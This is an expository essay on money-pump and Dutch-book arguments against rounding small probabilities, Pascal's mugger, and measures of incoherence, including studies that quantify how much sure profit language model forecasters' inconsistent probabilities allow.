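The agent prefers *A* to *B*, as almost anyone would. Now suppose that it gets *A* or *B* only if an event with probability 0.02 occurs, and gets *C* otherwise. With *B*, the chance of losing the million is now 0.01, so the agent ignores it. It has a 0.99 chance of $1 with *B* and only a 0.98 chance with *A*, so it now prefers *B*. This reversal violates Independence, and it would happen however large the loss was.

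The pump has two steps. The agent starts with the gamble that gives *B* if the event occurs and *C* otherwise.

1. The exploiter offers to replace the gamble with an identical one for a fee, say half a cent.
2. If the agent refuses and the event occurs, the exploiter offers to exchange *B* for *A*.

The agent foresees that it would accept the exchange at step 2, because by then the chance of losing a million dollars would be one half. So it compares paying the fee with refusing to pay and making the exchange later.

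| Plan | Event does not occur (0.98) | Event occurs, *B* would win (0.01) | Event occurs, *B* would lose (0.01) | Value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the fee, keep *B* | $1 | $1 | −$1,000,000 | $0.99 |
| Pay the fee | $0.995 | $0.995 | −$1,000,000.005 | about $0.985 |
| Refuse the fee, exchange *B* for *A* | $1 | $0 | $0 | $0.98 |

The agent pays the fee. It ends up half a cent worse off in every outcome than if it had refused both offers.

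Kosonen examines several ways out:

- **Not thinking ahead.** An agent that judges each offer in isolation refuses the fee, but a reversed pump catches it. It starts with the plan in the bottom row, pays half a cent to replace *A* with *B*, and then changes back if the event occurs.
- **Sticking to a plan.** The agent could resolve to keep *B* and refuse both offers. If the event occurs, it must then accept an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could walk away for nothing. Kosonen says that no reasonable theory recommends this.
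- **Avoiding plans it would not choose from the full list.** This rule gives no advice here, because paying leads to the middle row and refusing leads to the bottom row, and the agent would have chosen the top row.
- **Refusing to pay for what it could keep for free.** This blocks the original pump, but in a version with three options the agent pays two fees' worth for something it could have had for one. A broader rule against overpaying fixes that. It fails if the exploiter changes the probabilities slightly, so that the agent is paying for a minute improvement.

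A defender of rounding could reply that the agent never had the option of keeping *B* for free, since it knew it would exchange *B*. Kosonen answers that the agent lacked this option only because of its own preferences, which are what the pump is meant to test. She concludes that there is no plausible way to escape the pump and that it greatly weakens the case for rounding.

The agent pays half a cent for a plan with a true expected loss of about $9,999, and rejects one with an expected gain of 98 cents. Anyone who could take the other side of the million-dollar gamble would, on average, earn far more than the fee. Kosonen also observes that the agent would, if it could, commit at the start to keeping *B* without finding out whether the event had occurred, and so turn down free information that could save it a million dollars.

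### Cibinel's dilemma

Every outcome of the 1,000-ticket lottery is improbable, yet an agent should not ignore them all, so any rule for rounding must separate the improbable outcomes that matter from those that don't. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for doing this either gives verdicts as extreme as the ones rounding was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. Cibinel adds that letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

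An agent that follows Tail Discounting can still reach the extreme verdicts. Suppose it ignores the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes, and already has a 50% chance of a prize worth $1 million. Raising that chance to 50.0001% affects neither tail, so the agent will pay $1 for it. If the prize is large enough, the agent will also pay $1 for an increase of a trillionth of a percentage point. Tarsney argues that most practical cases are like this. A voter slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than giving a hopeless candidate a tiny chance. A mugger could likewise offer to improve the agent's roughly even chance of a prize.

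Circular preferences allow the oldest kind of money pump. Gustafsson describes an academic who prefers contract *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. A dean who charges $20 for each exchange can move the academic from *A* to *C* to *B* and back to *A*, and collect $60 each time around.

Tarsney shows more broadly that preferences that never change in response to tiny shifts in probability must either be circular, violate a weak dominance principle or treat some outcome as impossible to improve or worsen. He suggests that rationality allows an agent to have no settled preference in such cases. This seems more honest than setting an exact threshold, but an agent facing the mugger must still choose how to respond.

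### Rounding because the evidence is vague

Rethink Priorities defends a narrower policy of rounding only credences that reflect ignorance about how the world works, and not known chances such as those of a fair coin. It compares evidence to a ruler marked in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. In the same way, our evidence about a mugger with magic powers cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in two billion, or from zero.

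Those differences can decide which choice maximises expected value. In Monton's example, a mugger promises you $1 billion for your wallet, and you think the chance of getting it is one in a billion. You might also meet a second mugger who will offer $2 billion for the same wallet. If the chance of getting the $2 billion is above one in 2 billion, you should keep the wallet. Nobody can estimate such probabilities, and there are countless other remote possibilities to compare, so Monton recommends ignoring them all.

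This version avoids the worst results above. The chances in the 1,000-ticket lottery and Kosonen's million-dollar gamble are known, so the agent would not round them down to zero. The threshold is also less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is. However, when probabilities are vague, the agent could still have the same problem as the forecaster that ruled out each way the dam could fail but not failure in general.

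Rethink Priorities worries most about a case that Kosonen and the philosopher Richard Chappell have discussed. An asteroid will destroy the Earth unless someone deflects it. A billion people could each fire a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of success. If they all fire, the chance of survival is about 63%. If each ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires. The narrower policy does not round known chances like these to zero. But suppose the evidence shows only that each missile's chance is between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding it to zero then seems reckless.

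Rethink Priorities replies that when the evidence allows a range of credences, an agent may choose among them on practical grounds. Wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth, so the agent should act on a higher credence. That is sensible, but it makes the decision depend on the size of the stakes again, and the mugger's method is to raise the stakes. The best remaining reason to refuse the mugger is that other remote possibilities, such as the second mugger, point the other way. This suggests that the possibilities roughly cancel out, but it doesn't justify treating the mugger's honesty as impossible.

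### Who can exploit each policy

| Policy | Who can exploit it | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded utility, with credences that fall more slowly than promises grow | Anyone who can describe a large enough prize | Expected |
| Bounded utility | A liar who is believable enough to push the agent's credence above *c*/*U* | Expected |
| Credences that fall in proportion to the promise | No mugger whose first promise fails, though the agent may dismiss real opportunities | Missed gains |
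| Rounding each outcome separately | Anyone who can divide a likely event into unlikely parts | Sure |
| Stochastic or Tail Discounting | Anyone who knows the threshold and can arrange a series of offers | Sure, though the fee may be small |
| Coherent certainty about one outcome | Anyone who knows that the outcome is doubtful | Only if the agent is wrong |

Combining bounded utility with small positive credences seems the safest of these policies. It stops the mugger by limiting how much a prize can be worth, so the agent can still charge a realistic price for bets on unlikely events. Rounding also stops the mugger, but an agent that rounds the probability of the dam's failure to zero will again give the tickets away.

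## How large a sure loss AI forecasts allow

The sure losses described so far range from half a cent to $1,000, but these amounts are a poor way to compare forecasters because the bettor chooses the stakes. A fair comparison needs a measure that depends only on the forecasters' prices. Statisticians and philosophers devised several in the early 2000s, and researchers now apply similar measures to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Every model they have tested has given some contradictory forecasts, but the size of the contradictions varies about a hundredfold.

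### Whether a Dutch book has a size

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, treat a Dutch book as either possible or not. A bettor who can win anything for certain can win any amount by multiplying every stake by the same number. They therefore count contradictions and ignore their size. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe the classical argument as one about a bookie who can extract arbitrary amounts.

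In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) argue that the stakes depend on how much the gambler wants to bet, not on how incoherent the bookie is. They therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets and look for the bets that make this ratio highest, so doubling every stake changes nothing. The forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain loses 10 cents on two $1 tickets, or 5 cents per dollar staked. With credences of 0.6 and 0.41, it would lose only half a cent per dollar, though a yes-or-no test would class both pairs of credences simply as incoherent.

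Almost everyone would also fail a yes-or-no test of coherence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next. The two forecasts contradict each other, but nobody would discard the model for that. Statisticians who test every hypothesis at the 5% level are incoherent too. In one case that Schervish and colleagues work through, this practice amounts to giving the same hypothesis a prior probability of 0.76 at one level of measurement noise and 0.67 at another. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* uses the ratio to separate slightly incoherent procedures like this from grossly incoherent ones.

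The size of a set of bets can reasonably be measured by the total stake or by the largest single stake. Suppose a bookie will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 60 cents for a $1 ticket against it. The bookie is sure to lose 20 cents. If each ticket counts as a $1 stake, that is 0.1 of the total stake and 0.2 of the largest single stake. The choice of measure matters far more when the probabilities are small. The agent that rounded each ticket's chance of winning a 1,000-ticket lottery to zero gave away 1,000 promises to pay $1 and was certain to lose $1, which is 0.001 of the total stake but all of the largest single stake. Tests of language models usually divide the loss by the total stake, which makes contradictions spread over many tiny probabilities look small.

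### Guaranteed profit as a distance

The guaranteed profit is the most a bettor can be sure of winning per unit of total stake. Suppose a forecaster has prices *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for *n* events. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 if it does not. The bettor chooses a stake *b*ᵢ on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. In outcome *j* the bettor wins

*b*₁(*M*₁ⱼ − *p*₁) + … + *b*ₙ(*M*ₙⱼ − *p*ₙ).

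The guaranteed profit is the most the bettor can make in the worst of these outcomes while keeping |*b*₁| + … + |*b*ₙ| at or below 1. Finding it is a linear programming problem, which computers solve routinely.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations.

| Tomorrow's return | Model's price | Bettor's trade | Nearest coherent price (rounded) |
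|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buys one third of a ticket | 0.4111 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buys one third of a ticket | 0.3944 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sells one third of a ticket | 0.8056 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their prices should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The payments on the tickets cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, or 0.01113.

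The last column shows that 0.01113 is also the smallest change that makes the prices coherent, measured by the price that moves furthest. This is true in general. Suppose some coherent set of prices is within *d* of every price the forecaster posts. At the coherent prices, any set of bets has an average profit of zero. At the posted prices, the average profit is therefore at most *d* per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average.

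Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that the bettor can win this much. In their game, the bettor chooses stakes and an opponent chooses a coherent set of prices at which to value the tickets. The theorem implies that the result is the same whoever chooses first. If the opponent does, the bettor puts the whole stake on the ticket whose posted price is furthest from its coherent value and earns that gap. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent prices that make the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the bettor's guaranteed profit.

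De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, found that computer scientists and philosophers had independently developed matching measures of inconsistency. Computer scientists measured how far the probabilities in a database must move to become consistent, and philosophers measured how much a bettor could win from the inconsistency. De Bona and Finger also proved that no measure can have all three of these seemingly desirable properties: being zero only for consistent credences, changing smoothly as the credences change, and being unaffected by any credence that belongs to no minimal set of contradictory credences.

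Suppose a forecaster gives 0.51 to rain with heat, 0.50 to rain without heat and 0.80 to rain. The first two credences contradict each other because they add up to more than 1, while the third is consistent with either of them alone. A test that looked only for the smallest sets of contradictory forecasts would find this pair and a guaranteed profit of 0.005 per unit of total stakes. But a bettor who uses all three prices can make 0.07 per unit, because the first two credences imply 1.01 for rain, which the forecaster prices at 0.80. This is a good reason to solve the linear program for the whole set of forecasts rather than check them in pairs.

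Checking a large set of credences for coherence can soon become impractical because, as with exact Bayesian updating, no fast general method is known. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits the bettor to a few related statements at a time, which keeps the calculation easy but can miss contradictions that involve more statements.

### Ten consistency checks

Paleka and colleagues ran the forerunner of the current tests. They took questions from news stories and from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated logically related questions, and asked the model each one separately. They checked the answers against ten rules. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and the credence in P times the credence in Q given P must equal the credence in both P and Q.

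They measured the size of a contradiction by the sure profit a bettor could make from it against an automated market maker. The market maker pays ln(*p*′) − ln(*p*) to anyone who moves the price of a true statement from *p* to *p*′, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. For example, prices of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation add up to 0.1 more than 1, and prices of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 less than 1. Both pairs guarantee a profit of 0.05 per unit staked, but the logarithmic measure is about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.06 for the second.

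Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when this measure reached 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, broke the negation rule on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites and gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases on 56%. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, partly because stronger models do better at both. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlation for individual rules varied widely. It was 0.92 for the rule about conditional probabilities on one set of questions and −0.36 for the negation rule on the other.

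Paleka and colleagues tried to repair the contradictions with a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. It became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts were not reliably more accurate. Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by straight-line distance, reduces their total squared error whatever happens, but it can make an individual forecast worse. If the rain forecaster changes 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45, the total falls by 0.005 whether or not it rains. If it does rain, the forecast of rain has got worse and the forecast of no rain has improved by slightly more, so someone who asks only one of the two questions isn't guaranteed a better answer.

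### Fourteen questions about a stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each model priced every event in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked.

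GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002067, or about $2 on a total stake of $1,000. Rounding cannot explain this profit, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, averaging 0.1994, or almost $200 on the same stake.

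The Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score, although the two rankings were similar. One likely reason is that next-day returns are hard to predict, so luck obscures differences in accuracy. Guaranteed profit does not depend on what the stock does, so researchers can measure it before the outcome. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for single trading days two, five and ten years ahead allowed guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

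Forecasters can therefore differ a hundredfold in coherence but only slightly in accuracy. The result about squared error implies that a guaranteed profit of 0.1994 over 14 events means contradictions alone added at least 0.0028 to Mistral Small 3.2's Brier score. That minimum is a modest part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst scores.

Andrews and Sarkar then added remarks to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions that should not have affected its forecasts. For example, the person asking mentioned having had coffee, a phone battery at 70%, or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the remarks raised the guaranteed profit, and the largest increases, about tenfold, came from the gut feeling and an expression of optimism. The gut feeling probably has such a large effect because it accompanies every question. It pulls the forecasts for an event and for its opposite towards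 70%, and they cannot both be 70% likely.

Adding a table of how often past returns fell in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but adding a news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. A bettor could therefore rely on the same contradictions recurring. Asking all 14 questions in one query removed almost all of the contradictions.

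### The same question in different words

Filbry and colleagues also found that models broke the rules more often in separate chats than in a single one. They asked three models about political and economic events, using ten sets of related questions to test each of three rules. In separate chats, the models broke the rules more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, where the model could see its earlier answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

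These answers came from separate chats, and the last column follows from them.

| Model | Question and answer | Related question and answer | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% | 0.115 |
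| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia's stock closes below $140 on some day in 2026: 30% | It closes below $130: 60% | 0.15 |

Counting violations gives the same weight to the answers about the Democrats and about Nvidia, although a bettor could make six times as much from the Nvidia prices. The count also includes at least one doubtful case. Qwen 2.5 gave a 70% chance that courts would block certain restrictions on postal voting and a 60% chance that courts would strike them down. Both answers could be right, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, but Filbry and colleagues treat the two statements as equivalent.

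*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books through negations and equivalent wordings, and reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise some equivalences. Dragonevskiy measured the effect in four small models. When every question had the same format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024. But when a bettor could trade between a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same statement, the average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. The larger model was consistent about capital cities but not about mountain heights or river lengths.

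Dragonevskiy also proves that some training data would produce this fault even in a model that learned the data perfectly. Suppose half the texts about a dam are by engineers who say it will hold, and half are by residents who say it will fail. Engineers write in a technical style 60% of the time and residents 40% of the time. A model that has learned these texts perfectly will give the dam a 60% chance of holding when asked in a technical style and a 40% chance when asked in a plain style. A bettor can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the dam holds, sell an identical ticket for 60 cents, and keep 20 cents whatever happens to the dam. More data of the same kind would not help. If all the engineers wrote in a technical style and all the residents in a plain style, the model would be certain that the dam would hold when asked in a technical style and certain that it would fail when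 asked in a plain style, and the bettor would make $1 on each pair of tickets.

Dragonevskiy considers the objection that the model is right to take style into account, because style is evidence about who wrote a text. The reply is that a user chooses how to phrase a question, and that choice is not evidence about the dam. This is convincing if the user wants a forecast about the dam, which is what a forecaster should provide. It is less clear how much the theorem explains about real chatbots, because developers train them further after they have learned to predict text. Dragonevskiy noticed the match with the theorem only after seeing the results and does not count it as a test.

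### Forecasts that agree because they are certain

A forecaster that allows only a low guaranteed profit may still be too certain, because dogmatic forecasts can be perfectly coherent. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to be an example, with a median guaranteed profit of only 0.0001 when the format stayed the same. Dragonevskiy measured the confidence of its answers as 1 minus their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% credence and 0 for certainty. Most answers scored close to 1. Even in the least confident category of questions, nine out of ten scored above 0.70, which corresponds to a credence above about 95% or below about 5%.

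The questions included fictional ones, for which such certainty is unjustified. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the larger models' apparent coherence is overconfidence, and that the measure cannot distinguish the two. SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, was confident mainly about facts it could have learned, so not all models show this pattern.

Training can produce the same problem. Dragonevskiy trained a small model against a simulated bettor who exploited contradictions between its answers. In two of the first four runs, the model's answers became more coherent but stopped matching the facts. In some of these failures, the model gave every statement a credence near 0.5, while in others it gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy on known facts mostly fixed this. The average profit from changing the format then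 fell from 0.116 to 0.041, and the model was slightly more accurate than one trained without the bettor.

Filbry and colleagues found that a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave probabilities of zero. They invented four proteins, described their properties, and asked the model to work out from two experimental results which protein was in the sample. The calculation requires a simulation, which the model could not run and which they had told it not to attempt.

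| Protein | Correct probability | Gemini without code | Gemini with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0 | 0.266 |

Without code, Gemini reasoned from each protein's average properties and ignored how much those properties varied, so it ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one. Its four probabilities add up to 1, so betting against it can't guarantee a profit. But someone who had done the calculation could take free tickets that pay $1 if the chosen protein is right, one for each of the two proteins, and expect to make 42 cents per pair. When Gemini could write and run a program, it got all four probabilities almost right.

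### Whether anyone could collect

Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits from these contradictions as a measure of incoherence, not as financial returns. The models' forecasts were not offers to trade, and nobody made money from them. To collect, a bettor would need one party to honour every price, and nothing commits a model to do that when it answers questions in separate chats.

An operator that wanted to trade on a model's forecasts could protect itself with a margin, buying tickets slightly below the stated probability and selling them slightly above it. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's theorem that the operator is safe from a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of prices fits between its buying and selling prices. The margin must therefore be at least the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which equals the guaranteed profit. On a typical set of forecasts,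 GPT-OSS-120B would need a margin of a fifth of a cent on each $1 ticket. Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents, which would put off most customers.

A margin that small does little to protect a forecaster that is coherent but wrong, such as the one that assigns zero probability to the dam's failure.

Andrews and Sarkar note that a model's responses may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. A model that answers 35% in one chat and 88% in another may have no settled opinion about Taiwan. The way a question is asked can also create contradictions. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, the letter marking one answer option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the results. These doubts matter less to someone who has to act on a model's numbers than to someone who wants to know what the model thinks.

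### Sure losses from changing one's mind

A forecaster whose prices are consistent with each other today can still contradict itself over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster as coherent over time if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after its next update. Exact conditioning guarantees this, but most machine-learning models update in other ways.

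Suppose a forecaster gives the dam a 5% chance of failing. An inspection is due, and the forecaster considers a good report and a bad one equally likely. Its updating method would give the dam a 1% chance of failing after a good report and a 5% chance after a bad one. It therefore expects its later credence to average 3%, although it says 5% now. A bettor can exploit this with a version of Lewis's scheme against agents that do not condition. The forecaster starts with $1,020 and makes these trades, all of which it considers fair:

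| Forecaster's trade | Good report | Bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket that pays $1,000 if the dam fails | −$50 | −$50 |
| Sells a promise to pay whatever that ticket is worth to it after the report | +$30 | +$30 |
| Keeps the promise | −$10 | −$50 |
| Sells an identical $1,000 ticket after the report | +$10 | +$50 |
| **Total** | **−$20** | **−$20** |

If the dam fails, the ticket that the forecaster bought pays for the one that it sold, so it loses $20 in every case.

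Reason and colleagues prove that this is the most anyone can extract from the forecaster in one update, provided that it must always have enough money to cover everything it has sold, without counting the tickets it holds. The largest sure loss, as a share of its starting wealth, is

*D* / (1 + *D*).

*D* is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the average later one, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Here *D* = 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so the largest loss is 0.02/1.02, or 1.96%, of the forecaster's money ($20 out of $1,020). The condition about cover limits the stakes, because after losing $20 the forecaster has exactly the $1,000 it might owe on the ticket it sold.

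The proof that no scheme does better uses the same condition. If the bettor is certain to take a share *L* of the forecaster's wealth, the contracts that the forecaster trades before the update can differ in value between outcomes by at most 1 − *L*. The bettor gains at most *D* times that difference, so *L* ≤ *D*(1 − *L*), which rearranges to the formula *L* ≤ *D*/(1 + *D*). Schervish and colleagues had found an expression of the same form for the statistician whose testing habits implied two different prior probabilities for one hypothesis.

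Even a forecaster with *D* = 1, the largest possible value, can lose at most half its money in one update. But a forecaster with *D* = 0.02 would lose half its money over 35 updates if it made the same mistake each time and kept trading.

### Whether incoherence reaches decisions

Even when no one bets against an agent, incoherent credences can do harm by leading it to choose badly. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek describes guiding action as one of the roles that incoherent credences may play worse than they need to. Reason and colleagues studied this problem for agents that must decide what information to collect.

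Suppose the dam's owner can afford only one of two inspections and wants the one that will reduce the forecaster's uncertainty more. The owner can calculate the reduction in two standard ways, starting from the uncertainty in either the current credence or the average later credence. The two methods always give the same result if the forecaster updates by conditioning, but can differ otherwise. In this example, the current credence is 0.05, which has an entropy of 0.286 bits.

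| | Inspection A | Inspection B |
|---|---|---|
| Later credence in failure | 0.01, whatever it finds | 0 or 0.10, equally likely |
| Average later credence | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Average later uncertainty | 0.081 bits | 0.234 bits |
| Reduction, starting from the current credence | 0.206 bits | 0.052 bits |
| Reduction, starting from the average later credence | 0 | 0.052 bits |

The forecaster becomes more certain after inspection A but learns nothing from it, because its later credence is the same whatever the inspectors find. If the owner started from the current credence, they would mistake that added certainty for knowledge and choose A.

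Reason and colleagues call an agent "action coherent" if it would act the same after replacing its current prediction with the average of its later ones. The test ignores contradictions that don't affect the agent's decisions. The researchers ran eight approximate machine-learning models on 1,000 simulated problems in which the model had to choose which data to acquire. The current prediction and the average later prediction led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. Using the current prediction gave worse results on average for all eight models.

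The loss from a wrong choice depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with, not on how incoherent it was. An accurate model loses little by choosing slightly worse data. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the calculations disagreed on 80% of the first model's decisions and 26% of the second's, and the loss per disagreement was almost nine times as large for the first model.

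Still, incoherence can do harm by itself. In a simpler experiment, Reason and colleagues kept the model and its predictions the same and changed only the calculation used to choose data. The model chose worse data than random selection when the calculation started from its current prediction, but did almost as well as exact conditioning when the calculation started from the average later prediction.

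They also warn that a model can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong if it conditions exactly on false assumptions. If a forecaster conditions and gives the dam's failure a credence of 0, it expects that credence to stay at 0, so *D* is 0 and the forecaster is action coherent. Both calculations imply that no inspection could reduce its uncertainty, so it would not pay for one.

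## How much a better-informed bettor can win from excessive certainty

Nobody can guarantee a profit against a forecaster that conditions exactly on false assumptions, but a better-informed bettor can expect one. Money-pump arguments set such cases aside. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) explains that losing to someone with more information doesn't show irrationality. That seems fair as a rule about who counts as irrational, but it doesn't limit how much the forecaster can lose. If a forecaster sells tickets that pay out when a dam fails for a tenth of a cent each, it will lose money to anyone who has read the failure records. If the bettor can keep raising the stakes, the forecaster will lose everything it has.

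Considering all the offers together doesn't protect the dam forecaster either, because its 1,000 tickets would still look like a dollar of income with no risk. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that a bookie who knows no more than the agent can exploit it only if the agent decides on each offer separately. The forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, for example, would have noticed that it was paying $1.10 for $1 if it had considered both tickets together.

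### A model that misreads its evidence

In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani study an agent that learns about the world step by step while a bookmaker offers it a bet at each step. The world is in one of several states, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which one. It may have the wrong likelihoods, meaning that it is mistaken about how probable the evidence is in each state. It accepts only bets that it expects to profit from.

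Their first result is that wrong likelihoods do not normally expose the agent to a sure loss. The agent avoids one as long as each of its credences is a weighted average of the credences that might replace it at the next step, and Bayes' rule ensures this even when the likelihoods are wrong. Their second result is that a bookmaker can offer the agent bets that lose it money on average in at least one state and make it money on average in none, unless the true likelihoods could have produced the agent's credences from some prior.

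In one of their examples, a startup is either good or bad and does not know which. Owning it is worth 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad. A good firm passes its first milestone with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 1/3. After that, results tend to repeat. A good firm passes with probability 3/4 after a pass and 1/2 after a miss, while a bad firm passes with probability 1/2 after a pass and 1/4 after a miss. The startup wrongly treats the milestones as independent and applies the first milestone's probabilities to all of them.

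It therefore becomes too certain after a streak. If it starts with even odds, four passes in a row bring it to odds of 16 to 1 that it is good, but the correct odds are 6.75 to 1. A venture capitalist can exploit this with two offers that each depend on the startup's record.

| Record | Startup's credence that it is bad | Correct credence | Offer | Startup's gain if good | Startup's gain if bad |
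|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 5.9% | 12.9% | A cheap loan, but the lender takes half the firm if it is bad | +0.010 | −0.157 |
| Pass, miss, miss, pass | 50% | 42.9% | The investor buys the firm for 0.51 | −0.157 | +0.177 |

The startup expects to profit from either offer, so it accepts whichever one it gets. A good firm has a 28% chance of four passes and a 4.2% chance of the mixed record, so it loses 0.0037 on average. A bad firm's respective chances are 4.2% and 3.1%, so it loses 0.0010 on average. Any single firm may profit, but the venture capitalist profits from a large enough group of firms, whatever the mix of good and bad.

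The startup would not necessarily discover its mistake by collecting more data. Over many milestones, its credence converges on the truth about whether it is good, and a good firm passes two thirds of the time, exactly as the startup's false model predicts. It could find the mistake by testing whether passes tend to follow passes, but its model gives it no reason to check.

Earlier work used a standard similar to an average loss in every state. *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction* (2008) uses a definition from the statisticians Heath and Sudderth, who call forecasts incoherent if a gambler can expect to gain at least some fixed amount whatever the unknown quantities are.

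The first result has an exception. An agent can suffer a sure loss if it still gives some probability to a state that its evidence has ruled out. Suppose an inspection report proves that the dam's east wall cannot fail this year, but the forecaster misreads it and keeps a 5% credence in a failure there. A bettor who understands the report can sell the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if the wall fails this year, charge 4 cents, and be certain to keep the 4 cents. The forecaster suffers a sure loss because it is not certain enough, whereas unjustified certainty usually brings only a possible loss. But evidence about dams is rarely that conclusive, and a bettor who wrongly thinks it is will be making the dogmatist's mistake of being too certain.

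### What the bookmaker must know

The venture capitalist needs a better model of how the milestones work, but doesn't need to know whether a particular startup is good or how many startups are good. The model can even be somewhat wrong. Catonini and Lanzani give a formula for how much error a bookmaker can tolerate, based on how far the agent's credences are from any that the true likelihoods would allow. For this startup the formula gives a factor of about 1.78, so the venture capitalist can misjudge the relative chances of the two records by almost that much, for both good and bad firms, and still find a pair of offers that works.

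The bookmaker doesn't need to know the agent's credences in advance. Catonini and Lanzani point out that a bookmaker could use trial and error to find bets the agent will accept, and that an investor in a financial market might assemble a losing combination of assets on their own.

These results concern how an agent interprets evidence, not the credences it starts with. A forecaster that starts with a credence of 0 in the dam's failure can also avoid this kind of Dutch book, provided it has a second set of credences, based on the true likelihoods, to use if something it thought impossible happens. Anyone who buys its tickets loses money if the dam holds, so the bets don't guarantee a profit. To profit from the zero, a bettor needs some idea of how often dams fail.

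### How fast the bettor's wealth grows

In the startup example, the bets were a fixed size. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast a well-informed gambler can grow their money by reinvesting the winnings.

Suppose each of a long series of independent events has true probability *p*. For each event, the forecaster sells tickets at price *q* that pay $1 if the event happens, and tickets at price 1 − *q* that pay $1 if it does not. Before each event, the bettor puts a share *b* of its wealth into tickets on the event and the rest into tickets against it. One ticket of each kind costs $1 in total and always returns $1, so a matched pair is equivalent to cash, and the bettor can spend all its wealth on tickets without risking all of it. Its wealth is multiplied by *b*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not.

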